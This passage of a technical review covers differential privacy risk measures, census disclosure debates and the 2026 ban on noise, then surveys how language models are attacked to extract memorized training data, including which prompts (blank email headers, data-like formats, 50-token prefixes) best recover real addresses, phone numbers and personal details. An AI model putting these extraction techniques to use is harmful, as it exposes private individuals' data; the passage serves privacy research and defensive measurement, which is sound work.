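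No measure meets all 13 criteria. One criterion requires accurate answers to an unlimited number of analyses, which would let anyone reconstruct the confidential data. In their assessment, the counterfactual comparison meets nine criteria and the prior-to-posterior comparison eight. Absolute risk meets three, or only one if the attacker must also link the target to a record. The counterfactual and prior-to-posterior comparisons differ only on composition, the adding up of risk across releases, which the prior-to-posterior comparison fails. Kazan and Reiter partly fill this gap by showing that an attacker's posterior-to-prior ratios multiply over successive releases.

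The argument against limiting absolute risk, which depends only on the posterior, rests largely on two cases. A neighbour may already be nearly certain of someone's race, so such a limit could block even a heavily distorted national population count. In 2010, 89 percent of Montana's population was white, so anyone who knew that a person lived there could guess the person's race with 89 percent accuracy. An agency that limited absolute risk might therefore have to withhold the state's racial composition, a basic demographic fact.

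But the choice of criteria partly settles the result. If a release that reveals nothing must count as low risk, any measure based only on the posterior will fail. Hotz and colleagues could reject that criterion, but their weighing of harms and benefits also requires comparing the posterior with the prior, because the harm a release adds depends on the posterior minus the prior. That difference is about 0.08 for the clinic worker and close to zero for the neighbour. For an attacker whose probability rises from one in a million to ten in a million, it is 0.000009, despite a ratio of 10. Calculating the difference requires both the prior and the ratio. Jarmin and colleagues come close to the same view when they accept that a tenfold increase may be tolerable from a starting probability of 0.0001 and less so from a higher one.

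A comparison is also preferable for practical reasons. The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) calls both absolute and relative risk useful, but notes that a data producer can control only the relative risk. The producer cannot change what an attacker already knows. Hotz and colleagues concede that it can be difficult to find out or assume what attackers know, and they propose calculating absolute risk for a range of possible attackers.

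Three critical letters followed in 2024. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues restated their case in *The key role of absolute risk in the disclosure risk assessment*. In *The counterfactual framework in Jarmin et al*, Muralidhar, Ruggles and colleagues denied that the framework measures respondents' disclosure risk at all. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues wrote in *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations* that they had shown that small-area data increase the risk of identifying people's race, comparing posterior with prior, but that Jarmin and colleagues had judged this work by the counterfactual standard. They added that the Bureau's simulated attack on the 2010 tables had not used the counterfactual standard either. This is a fair objection to the Bureau's argument, because a count of correct reidentifications does not show how many depended on the person's own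 record.

### Deriving epsilon from tolerated risk

Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, use absolute and relative risk together to choose ε. An agency sets the highest posterior it will tolerate for each prior, a function they call a risk profile. For each prior, it then finds the largest ε that keeps the attacker's posterior within that limit, and it uses the smallest of these values. The calculation does not use the confidential data, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

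Let p be the attacker's prior probability that a person is in the data, and q the probability that the person's record has the sensitive value if it is there. Under pure DP with add/remove neighbours,

posterior-to-prior ratio ≤ 1 / [pq + e^(−2ε)·p(1 − q) + e^(−ε)·(1 − p)]

The three terms in the brackets cover the cases where the person is in the data with the sensitive value, in the data without it, or absent. The middle term contains 2ε because it concerns the record's contents rather than the person's presence.

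One of their examples is a healthcare provider that wants to publish counts of people with a particular cancer. Everyone in the data has the disease, so the secret is whether a person is there at all, and q can be set to 1. The provider does not want an attacker with a low prior to get above a probability of 0.25. An attacker with a higher prior may at most triple it. The tolerated ratio is therefore 0.25/p or 3, whichever is larger. With q = 1 the formula reduces to Bayes' rule in odds form:

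largest ε = log(tolerated posterior odds / prior odds)

| Prior | Tolerated ratio | Tolerated posterior | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.85 |
| 1/12 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 3.04 |

The strictest requirement comes from a prior of 1/12, where the two rules meet. The prior odds are 1 to 11 and the tolerated posterior odds are 1 to 3, so ε is log(11/3), or 1.30. With the noise distribution that Kazan and Reiter use, the typical error is about one person, and the provider would publish the exact count 57 percent of the time.

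If the provider had capped the ratio at 3 for every attacker, ε would have been only 0.55, with a typical error of about 2.5 people. Most of the increase from 0.55 to 1.30 comes from narrowing the attack. A cap of 3 for attackers who want to know only whether someone is in the data allows an ε of 1.10, and allowing larger ratios at small priors raises it to 1.30. The higher ε gives less protection to people whose presence in the data is already known and whose other characteristics are secret. For them, the likelihood ratio can reach e^2.6, or about 13.

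The profile also sets no effective limit for priors above 1/3, since tripling them would give a probability above 1. Differential privacy still limits the posterior for these priors, so at ε = 1.30 an attacker with a prior of 1/2 can reach a posterior of at most 0.79.

Kazan and Reiter suggest that agencies compare the accuracy that several profiles allow. They illustrate this with infant deaths in Durham County, North Carolina, which had 4,012 births in 2020. The national target was at most 6.0 deaths per 1,000 births. Suppose the true rate differed from the target by 0.25, and the agency wanted less than a 10 percent chance that noise would move the published rate to the wrong side of the target. It would need the most permissive profile they considered, with a posterior cap of 0.5 or a ratio cap of 5, and an ε of about 2.20. The actual rate was 6.2, only 0.2 from the target, so even that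 profile would not have been enough. An agency that keeps loosening its profile until the statistics are accurate enough is no longer basing ε on the risk it first decided to tolerate.

The method assumes that an attacker's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on the target's record. This excludes the insurer, who would revise the disease rate on learning that one smoker was ill, and attackers who reason from one family member to another. Under this assumption, a release that left out the target's record would not change the attacker's belief about the target, so the relative and counterfactual measures agree. General knowledge could otherwise make the posterior-to-prior ratio arbitrarily large.

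### The census guarantee for a Bayesian attacker

The healthcare provider can rely on a fixed ceiling for the likelihood ratio, but the Census Bureau's zCDP guarantee sets no such ceiling. Kifer and colleagues describe how the ratio varies from one release to the next. With Gaussian noise, its logarithm has mean ρ and variance 2ρ if the difference between two datasets uses the whole budget. They put ρ at 2.63 for the whole redistricting release, including both the housing tables and the counts of people.

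They also stress that protection depends on what the attacker wants to know. Suppose an attacker knows everything about Jessie except which of two blocks in the same block group she lives in. Moving her from one block to the other changes only block-level counts, which together have a ρ of 0.103. Their formulas give the following results for a strong attacker, leaving aside the totals that the Bureau published exactly.

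| What the attacker is trying to distinguish | ρ | Median likelihood ratio for the truth | Ratio exceeded in 1 release in 100 | Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two datasets whose difference uses the whole budget | 2.63 | 14 | 2,900 | 49% |
| Two blocks in one block group | 0.103 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3% |

An attacker could learn a great deal under the figures in the top row but very little under those in the bottom row. A likelihood ratio of 14 would raise a prior of 0.2 to 0.78, while a ratio of 1.1 would raise it only to 0.22.

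Hotz and colleagues object that publishing exact totals can break the rule that further processing leaves a differential privacy guarantee intact. Jarmin and colleagues answer that the comparison can be adapted to the published state populations by using a different counterfactual, in which Jessie still reports her true state but all her other answers may change. The guarantee then covers everything about her except the state she lives in.

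### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the US Commerce Department prohibited the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) lists accurate and objective public information as a primary objective and commits the department to balancing accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity and relevance. The bureaus must first try coarsening (rounding, grouping or publishing ranges) and may withhold values only as a last resort. The order specifies permitted methods but no measure of disclosure risk.

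In *An American privacy emergency*, a statement co-signed by other leading researchers, Dwork (2026) argues that the order will make statistics less useful, weaken protection, or both. Dwork says the ban also covers data swapping, which the Bureau has used in census publications since 1990, and attributes the order to political interest rather than scientific merit. Dwork cites an advocacy group's complaint that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census.

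The statement also argues that coarsening can fail to protect confidentiality. In its example, a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company, and the agency publishes only totals that combine at least two businesses. Suppose the totals are 13 employees for the southern town's two businesses, 17 for the two breweries, and 16 for the county's two publicly owned businesses, the northern brewery and the southern bottler. The northern brewery must then have (17 + 16 − 13)/2 = 10 employees.

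With coarsening, what a landlord learned would also depend on how many other residents with the same characteristics the landlord already knew about. Suppose the Bureau published block counts in ranges of 0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on. A landlord who knew of two other residents with the combination of characteristics the tenant might have would learn nothing, because the true count would be 2 or 3, which are in the same range. A landlord who knew of four would learn for certain whether the tenant had that combination, because the true count would be 4 or 5, which are in different ranges. With the census noise, both landlords would have faced the same uncertainty.

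The two bureaus have begun to adapt to the order. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had been about to adopt noise but now uses aggregation and rounding. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that Census Bureau leaders said on August 2 that they were not discontinuing any data products. But *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), by the data users' association APDU, reported an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey that month. On September 1, North Carolina's state budget office wrote that the order had left most decisions open, including which statistical products it covers (North Carolina OSBM, 2026).

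## Privacy bounds that take the attacker's prior as an input

Some limits on an attacker's gain require only the attacker's prior and the privacy guarantee, so they apply both to noisy counts and to models trained with DP-SGD. The census audit's method is harder to transfer because it depends on an exact formula for the noise in each count, and nobody has a comparable formula for how one training record affects the text that a language model generates.

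### A limit on the average posterior-to-prior ratio

Kazan and Reiter calculate the average posterior-to-prior ratio separately for each prior. A general limit follows from their definition in a few lines, although the derivation here is not from their paper. Let P(y) be the probability of output y if a fact about the target is true, Q(y) its probability if the fact is false, and p the attacker's prior. By Bayes' rule,

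ratio after output y = P(y) / [p·P(y) + (1 − p)·Q(y)]

Averaging over the outputs that occur when the fact is true gives

average ratio = Σ P(y)² / [p·P(y) + (1 − p)·Q(y)]

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of P(y) and Q(y). The reciprocal of a weighted average of positive numbers is never larger than the weighted average of their reciprocals, so

1 / [p·P(y) + (1 − p)·Q(y)] ≤ p/P(y) + (1 − p)/Q(y)

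Multiply both sides by P(y)² and add up over all outputs. The first term on the right becomes p, because the probabilities P(y) sum to 1. The second becomes 1 − p times the sum of P(y)²/Q(y), which is exp(D₂), where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. Therefore

average ratio ≤ p + (1 − p)·exp(D₂)

Under zCDP, D₂ is at most 2ρ, so the average ratio for an attacker with a very small prior is at most about exp(2ρ). The table compares this limit with the averages from the audit's own formulas.

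| What the attacker uses | Total ρ | Prior | Limit | Average ratio in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block count only | 0.099 | 1/2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Block count only | 0.099 | 1/10 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Block count only | 0.099 | 1/864 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Counts at all six levels, with a target known to be unique at each | 0.549 | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| Counts at all six levels, with a target known to be unique at each | 0.549 | very small | 3.00 | 3.0 |

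The limit is nearly exact for small priors and loose for large ones. With a prior of 1/2, even an attacker who became certain would have a ratio of only 2, so the limit of 2.00 in the fourth row does not rule anything out.

The limit also applies only to the average. A released block count of 5 gives the attacker with a prior of 1/864 a ratio of 2.44, twice the limit. Gaussian noise puts no ceiling on the likelihood ratio, so a very rare output could make this attacker almost certain, with a posterior-to-prior ratio close to 864. For attackers who want to know whether someone is in the data, *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) instead limits the ratio for individual outputs and calculates how often, at most, that limit can fail under Gaussian noise.

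The derivation assumes a strong attacker, but it also works for one who knows less, as long as the attacker's beliefs about the other records do not depend on the target's record.

The derivation isn't specific to counts, and the standard privacy accounting for DP-SGD also yields D₂. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the guarantee for training that uses every example at every step. If training takes T steps and the noise has a standard deviation of σ times the clipping length, D₂ is at most T/σ² when the attacker is trying to learn whether a record was in the data. D₂ can be four times as large when the attacker knows the record was there and is trying to learn its contents, because replacing one clipped gradient with another can shift the total twice as far as adding or removing one.

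Most training uses a random sample of examples at each step. If each example enters a step with probability q, Hayes and colleagues' analysis reduces the attacker's problem to distinguishing two sets of T noisy numbers. In one set every number is pure noise, and in the other a random fraction q of them are shifted by 1. Working out D₂ for this comparison gives

exp(D₂) ≤ [1 + q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1)]^T

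This again concerns a record's presence. A developer who knows q, σ and T can therefore limit the average ratio without running an attack.

### Baseline success and reconstruction

Someone trying to recover a phone number from a model probably cares more about the chance of getting it right than about the average change in belief. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes proposed a measure of this chance, called reconstruction robustness, in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022). It assumes a strong attacker who also has the trained model and knows the training procedure. The attack succeeds if the attacker's guess at the missing record falls within a chosen distance of the truth.

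The limit on success depends on the prior through a single number, the baseline success κ, which is how often the attacker's best guess would be right without the model. Balle and colleagues prove two limits:

success ≤ κ·exp(ε) under pure DP

success ≤ exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √ρ)²) under zCDP, if ρ is less than log(1/κ)

A privacy budget far too large to hide one bit of information may still protect a long number. For a phone number with seven unknown digits, κ is one in ten million and log(1/κ) is 16.1. A release with the 2020 census's total ρ of 2.56 would limit the attacker's chance of success to 0.3 percent. For a yes-or-no fact with a baseline of 1/2, log(1/κ) is only 0.69, which is less than 2.56, so the formula gives no limit.

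*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the same pattern for records of d numbers. Reconstruction fails when ρ is well below the record's entropy, which measures how much information the attacker lacks, and becomes possible when ρ is around d. If the attacker already knows that the record lies in a smaller space of s dimensions, the threshold falls to around s.

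Balle and colleagues' limits average over possible records and, under zCDP, also over the model's outputs. They count only correct guesses, so a wrong prior cannot make an attacker more successful than the right one would. They do not measure how strongly the attacker believes a guess, which can rise even when the prior is wrong, as in Kifer and colleagues' example of the 100 Hispanic people, where a badly mistaken attacker became almost certain about Jessie after seeing one noisy count.

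Balle and colleagues also prove a partial converse for attackers who have narrowed the missing record to two candidates and have a particular prior over the pair, which depends on ε. If a training method keeps exact reconstruction sufficiently unlikely for every such pair, it must satisfy DP. Developers can therefore accept a weaker guarantee than DP normally aims for only if they assume that attackers know less.

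In Balle and colleagues' experiments, training with DP defeated their attack on a classifier of handwritten digits even when ε was far too large to prevent membership inference. This was partly because the attack was weak. Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker the noisy gradients from every training step, and when ε was large, their reconstructions were orders of magnitude closer to the original images than the earlier attack's. Their attack began to work well on handwritten digits at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and on small colour photographs between 1,000 and 10,000.

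Hayes and colleagues then gave the attacker a shortlist of n equally likely records, one of which was the target. The baseline, which is the chance of guessing the target from the shortlist alone, is 1/n. For example, an attacker who wants the four digits on a car's licence plate has a shortlist of 10,000. With n = 2 the task resembles membership inference, and a longer shortlist represents an attacker who knows less.

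The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced, subtracts the known records' gradients from the noisy gradients, and picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the remainder. Hayes and colleagues also derived a new upper limit. It is the highest probability that a set of outputs can have when the target is in the training data, if the set's total probability is at most κ when the target is absent. They estimate this limit by simulation.

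With shortlists of ten photographs, the attack succeeded almost as often as the new limit allowed at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The older zCDP formula gave no useful limit at ε = 10 or 100. The gap between the attack's success rate and the new limit grew when shortlists were longer and ε was large.

One of their experiments shows why ε alone is not enough to predict an attacker's success. They trained models for 100 steps and varied the share of examples used at each step, adjusting the noise to keep ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They found the following with a baseline of 10 percent.

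| Share of examples used at each step | Upper limit on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

### One bound for three kinds of attack

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extend this approach to any computation that satisfies f-DP:

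success ≤ 1 − f(baseline success)

The same formula covers attackers who want to reconstruct a record, infer one attribute of it, or re-identify a person. Re-identification here means finding a description that fits the target but none of the records the attacker already knows, and whose probability of fitting by chance is below a set limit.

The proof starts with the case where the target's record is z. Let a be the probability of an output on which the attack succeeds when the computation uses every record except z. By the definition of f-DP, the probability of such an output when z is included is at most 1 − f(a).

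We next average over the possible values of z, weighted by the attacker's prior. The curve 1 − f is concave (it flattens as it rises), so the average of 1 − f(a) is at most 1 − f(average a).

Finally, the average of a is the attacker's success rate when the output is independent of the target's record. With such an output, the attacker can do no better than the best guess made without it, so the average is at most the baseline. Since 1 − f never decreases, replacing the average with the baseline gives the bound.

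For Gaussian noise the bound has a closed form, which *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) also uses in a related proof:

success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + √(2ρ))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the seven-digit phone number at ρ = 2.56, the result is 0.17 percent, about half the bound from Balle and colleagues' formula.

The landlord in the census audit guesses right 59 percent of the time, while the formula, with a baseline of 1/2 and a ρ of 0.099, allows a success rate of 67 percent. Kulynych and colleagues derive a tighter bound for attackers choosing between two possibilities with known prior probabilities, which gives 59 percent for the landlord.

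#### The state-level census data

Kulynych and colleagues applied their bound to the state-level data from the 2020 census, for which they give ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They measure risk by the advantage, the success rate minus the baseline.

| Method | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|
| Standard analysis from ε and δ | more than 99 percentage points |
| Balle and colleagues' method | 73 percentage points |
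| Kulynych and colleagues' method | 52 percentage points |

All three figures are for the baseline at which the attacker's advantage is largest. An ε of 10.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 1. At that ρ, the Gaussian formula gives the largest advantage to an attacker with a baseline success rate of 24 percent, which could rise to 76 percent.

Other attackers gain much less. For an attacker inferring whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues report an advantage of under 0.001 percentage points. This figure fits an attacker who must answer yes or no, because the best guess without the data is "no", which is right 99.99 percent of the time, and the data would almost never provide enough evidence to change that answer.

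The result is different if the attacker has to pick the right value from 10,000 equally likely ones. The baseline is then 0.01 percent, and the Gaussian formula allows a success rate of about 1.1 percent. That is only about one percentage point above the baseline, but roughly 100 times as high. Whether the risk counts as small depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio, which is the question that divided Hotz and Jarmin.

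#### Fine-tuning a language model

In their second case study, Kulynych and colleagues used DP-SGD to train GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They asked how much noise a developer would need to add to keep any attacker's advantage in reconstructing a record below 15 percentage points.

Their bound required about 20 percent less noise than Balle and colleagues' method. Accuracy rose from 52 percent, barely better than chance, to 70 percent. The developer gives up no protection, because only the calculation of the risk has changed. In a similar test on photographs, with a limit of 25 percentage points, accuracy rose from 65 to 68 percent.

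The order-2 limit on the average ratio also applies to the same models. The least noisy one had an ε of 3.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its training used a σ of 0.57 and made three passes through the data (about 750 steps), with about 0.4 percent of the examples in each step. For an attacker who wants to know whether a particular sentence was in the training data, the formula for exp(D₂) gives an average posterior-to-prior ratio of at most about 1.3.

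An ε of 3.95 on its own would suggest likelihood ratios of up to 52. The two figures differ because ε has to cover all but the rarest outputs, while the average weights each output by its probability. A few training runs could still reveal far more than the average. Both figures apply to a single sentence, so they would not cover a person who had written many.

### Many targets and approximate matches

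The bounds so far concern one target, but someone attacking a language model may try to extract details about hundreds of people at once. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, start from a limit for each target under pure DP:

β = exp(ε) / (exp(ε) − 1 + 1/prior)

Here the prior is the probability that the attacker's guess about this target is right, before taking the output into account. The formula is Bayes' rule with the likelihood ratio set to its maximum, exp(ε), so it gives the same maximum posteriors as the earlier calculations for the landlord and the chatbot user. Unlike κ·exp(ε), this bound never exceeds 1.

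| Prior | β at ε = 1 | β at ε = 4 | β at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.9996 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.052 | 0.96 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 in a billion | 5 in 100 million | 2 in 100,000 |

The ε in this formula is for neighbouring datasets where one record is replaced by another, so a developer whose guarantee is for adding or removing one record has to double ε before using the formula, unless a direct calculation gives a lower value.

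Swanberg and colleagues prove that the total number of correct guesses is limited as if each guess were an independent coin toss with probability β of success. The proof takes the targets one at a time. Even if the attacker already knew the truth about all the earlier targets, Bayes' rule and the DP guarantee would still limit the probability of guessing the next one correctly to β.

Suppose an attacker has 100 targets, each with a secret that has ten equally likely values. Blind guessing would get about 10 right. With ε = 1, β is 0.23, so the attacker could expect to get at most about 23 right, and the chance of getting 35 or more would be under 1 percent. The targets can also have different priors, and then each target has its own β.

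Under (ε, δ)-DP, the probability of reaching a given number of correct guesses can be higher by up to δ times the number of targets. With 100 targets and δ = 10⁻⁵, that adds at most 0.001. In a version for f-DP, the analyst can choose the pair of ε and δ on the curve that gives the lowest limit. For a single target and Gaussian noise, Swanberg and colleagues find this version substantially tighter than Kulynych and colleagues' general bound.

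The same bound applies to approximate matches. The analyst decides what counts as a success and uses a blind guess's chance of success as the prior. If all birthdays are equally likely, the prior for guessing the exact day is 1/365, and with ε = 1 the attacker's chance of success is at most about 0.7 percent. If a guess within a week of the birthday also counts, the prior rises to 15/365 and the limit to about 10 percent. For text, an analyst might accept a name with one letter wrong or an address without the postcode.

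Swanberg and colleagues show that the formula can be exact for simple secrets. They show this for randomized response, a method that sometimes replaces a person's answer with a random one, if the prior is not too uneven. They also compared their bounds with attacks on GPT-2 using secrets of unequal probability, such as passwords and names.

The theorem requires the attacker's priors for different targets to be independent, but text from the web often violates this assumption. If two targets share a phone number, for example, the likelihood ratio can reach exp(2ε), so a β calculated from ε is too low.

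PAC privacy is a different kind of guarantee that also takes the attacker's baseline as an input. It limits mutual information, which measures how much the outputs reduce uncertainty about the data on average. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) applies it to a model that answers one query after another. The developer chooses the training set at random from a collection of candidates, and this choice determines the attacker's baseline. With a very small mutual information budget for each answer, an attacker with a baseline of 50 percent could reach at most 51.08 percent after a million answers, and one with a baseline of 1/128 would stay below 1 percent.

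### Who chooses the baseline

In most applications, nobody controls the attacker's baseline, so the analyst has to estimate it. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a model trained on medical records that include HIV status. A marketer who targets nobody in particular might use the share of the population with HIV as a baseline. A journalist could first look up a patient's age, sex and other details, and would then start from a different baseline.

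The bounds hold even if the attacker has the wrong prior, but an analyst who misjudges the baseline can set them too low. Suppose a developer uses an ε of 10 and assumes that every nine-digit password is equally likely. The table then gives a limit of 2 in 100,000. If an attacker has narrowed one person's password to ten equally likely candidates, the prior is 0.1 and the limit is 0.9996, so the guarantee offers that person almost no protection.

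Kulynych and colleagues warn that organisations could understate risk by reporting it for an unrealistically low baseline. For high-risk cases, such as releasing a model publicly, they suggest using the largest advantage over all baselines instead. Organisations then don't need to estimate what attackers know, but they lose most of the benefit of considering it. For example, under pure DP with ε = 10, the largest advantage is more than 99.9 percentage points.

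## What extraction tests assume the attacker knows

The prompt in an extraction test implies a baseline, even if the researchers do not state one. The table orders the common tests by how much the attacker must know.

| The attacker has | The model receives | What counts as success | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the format of the secret | A blank email header, or nothing | Any real address, or any long stretch of training text | The share of well-formed guesses that happen to be real |
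| A person's name | A sentence that names the person and stops before the detail | The right detail for that person | How well the name alone predicts the detail |
| The 50 tokens before the secret | Those tokens | The exact tokens that followed | How predictable the continuation is |
| A redacted copy of the document | The document with a gap in it | The exact missing detail | How well someone could fill the gap from the rest |
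| A list of n candidates | Any of these prompts, followed by each candidate in turn | The true candidate scores highest | 1/n, if all are equally likely |

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues distinguished three main kinds of attack by what the attacker has. In extraction, the attacker has no context. In reconstruction, the attacker has a redacted version of the text, and in inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates.

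### Requests that name nobody

The least informed attacker knows only what an email address looks like. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) simulated this attacker on seven open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. In each run they sent a model 5,000 prompts, searched the replies for email addresses and phone numbers, and counted the distinct ones that also appear in the Enron emails. The table gives three-run averages for two of the models, with about 6 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

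| Prompt | Addresses, GPT-J-6B | Phone numbers, GPT-J-6B | Addresses, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email header with every field blank | 374 | 76 | 263 |
| Sentence such as "please send an email to" | 114 | 59 | 18 |
| First twelve words of a real Enron email | 413 | 180 | 184 |

Real training text barely helped extract email addresses, and the smaller model produced more of them after a blank header. The training text did help with phone numbers on GPT-J-6B, where it more than doubled the count. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that the blank header works because it looks like the start of the emails in the training data. The sentence contains no more information about anyone than the blank header, but it produced fewer than a third as many addresses on GPT-J-6B.

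An attacker would still have to pick out the real addresses. Given the blank header, GPT-J-6B produced about 5,000 distinct strings per run that were formatted as email addresses, and 7.5 percent of them were in the Enron data. Without further clues, an attacker would put the probability that any one string is a real address at roughly 7.5 percent. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not recognise real addresses from the rest of the training data.

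The prior is harder to measure. Enron addresses often follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so someone could find some real addresses by combining common names, without any model. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that the models may have produced some addresses this way, but count them as leaks because they still expose a real person's contact details. All seven models had trained on the emails, so the experiment does not show how many addresses guesswork alone would have produced.

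The risk also varied greatly from person to person. Across all runs, the models produced only 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occur once in the training data, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur at least 50 times. The total is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone whose address appears in a single email.

If a test counts any training text as a success, an attacker who knows nothing can appear as dangerous as one who knows a lot. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked each output of three open models against the complete training data. They recorded how often an output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, across four combinations of model and training corpus.

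| Prompt | Outputs with a long stretch of training text |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9–41.4% |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close to the training data but not in it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |

Three of the four combinations produced long stretches of training text more often with no prompt than with the opening of a real document. Most of that text was licences, code and templates. Given a real opening, the model reproduced the document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of cases. Most of the other matches came from different documents, so they would not help an attacker who wanted to know how the original continued.

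### A name and other context

An attacker who targets a particular person must recover the correct details for that person. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested this using medical and legal questions posted on Reddit. They extended the questions into chatbot conversations and gave the users invented personal details. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 7B, an open model, on these conversations (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset). The attacker knows a user's name and sometimes other information, and gets 50 guesses at each detail.

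The original model cannot have learned the details because they are invented, so its success rate shows how often the same prompts lead to the right answer by guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the medical conversations.

| Knowledge besides the name | City, before fine-tuning | City, after | Email address, after | Date of birth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 0.2 |
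| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 0.4 |
| A two-sentence summary | 12.1 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| Demographic details | 12.4 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 1.5 |
| The subject area and usual format of the data | 7.6 | 22.3 | 21.1 | 0.2 |
| The conversation with personal details removed | 8.0 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 2.6 |

For cities, knowing the subject area and format of the data helped the attacker about as much as having the target's own redacted conversation, even though the format contains no facts about the target. As with the blank email header, a prompt that resembles the training data can be as useful as information about the person.

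The original model's success rate is an imperfect measure of the attacker's baseline. An attacker who learns more about someone, and uses the information well, cannot on average get worse at guessing where that person lives. But the original model did worse with the redacted conversation than with the name alone. Its baseline for the redacted conversation is therefore too low, which accounts for part of the measured gain.

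Dates of birth show how much this can matter. With only a name, the attacker found the right date about 0.2 percent of the time, the same rate as 50 random guesses if birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years. Adding demographic details, which can include a person's age, raised this to 1.5 percent. Someone who knew a person's exact age on a known day would have only about 365 dates to choose from, so 50 random guesses would succeed 14 percent of the time without any model.

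Furukawa and Oprea repeated the name-only test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they fine-tuned and queried through an online interface. The 50 guesses included the right email address 13.2 percent of the time, up from 5.5 percent before fine-tuning.

### The 50 tokens before the secret

Most published leakage rates come from discoverable extraction, a test that assumes the attacker has part of the training text. The test prompts a model with the first part of a training text and checks whether the model produces the second part exactly. Each part is usually 50 tokens long. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) uses a separate term, extractable memorization, for text that someone without access to the training data could extract.

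The assumption that an attacker knows the preceding text is more realistic for some documents than for others. The text before a phone number in an email signature may be a company's standard footer, which thousands of people have received. Hardly anyone would have the text before a phone number in a private letter without also having the number.

In the usual version of the test, the program always picks the most probable next token, so each text either passes or fails. Hayes and colleagues' paper on probabilistic extraction gives an example where this is misleading. The correct token ranked first in a model's predictions at every position of a 50-token continuation except the 37th, where it ranked second. Always taking the top token made the output diverge from the training text there, and the text failed the test. When the program instead drew each token at random from the 40 most probable,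 it produced the whole continuation 16.2 percent of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore define a text as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with a probability of p or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the required number of attempts is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.162, an attacker needs 4 attempts for an even chance of at least one success and 14 for a 90 percent chance. Researchers can calculate q from the token probabilities, so they need not generate thousands of outputs.

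A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3 percent of 10,000 Enron emails in the usual test, which always picks the most likely next token. When tokens were instead sampled randomly from the model's predictions, the share rose to as much as 9.0 percent with enough attempts. But an attacker with few attempts may extract less than the usual test suggests, because it took more than 17 attempts per email before 1.3 percent of the emails had at least an even chance of appearing.

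The choice of generation method can change which model appears safer. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B with top-token generation, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate with random draws at every number of attempts.

The probability q can be compared with the success rates in the privacy bounds, but it is not a posterior. It measures how often the model outputs the right text, and an attacker who sees an output must still judge whether it is right. To turn q into an advantage, a researcher would have to subtract the chance that a model trained without that example would produce the same text. Hayes and colleagues compare their rates with those for emails the model had not seen, but this kind of control needs careful matching.

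They describe their attacker as having "limited side information", although the test supplies the exact 50 tokens that came before the target. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), extraction of personal details rose sharply as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens, but only slightly after that. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a longer prompt extracts more only if the model has memorized more.

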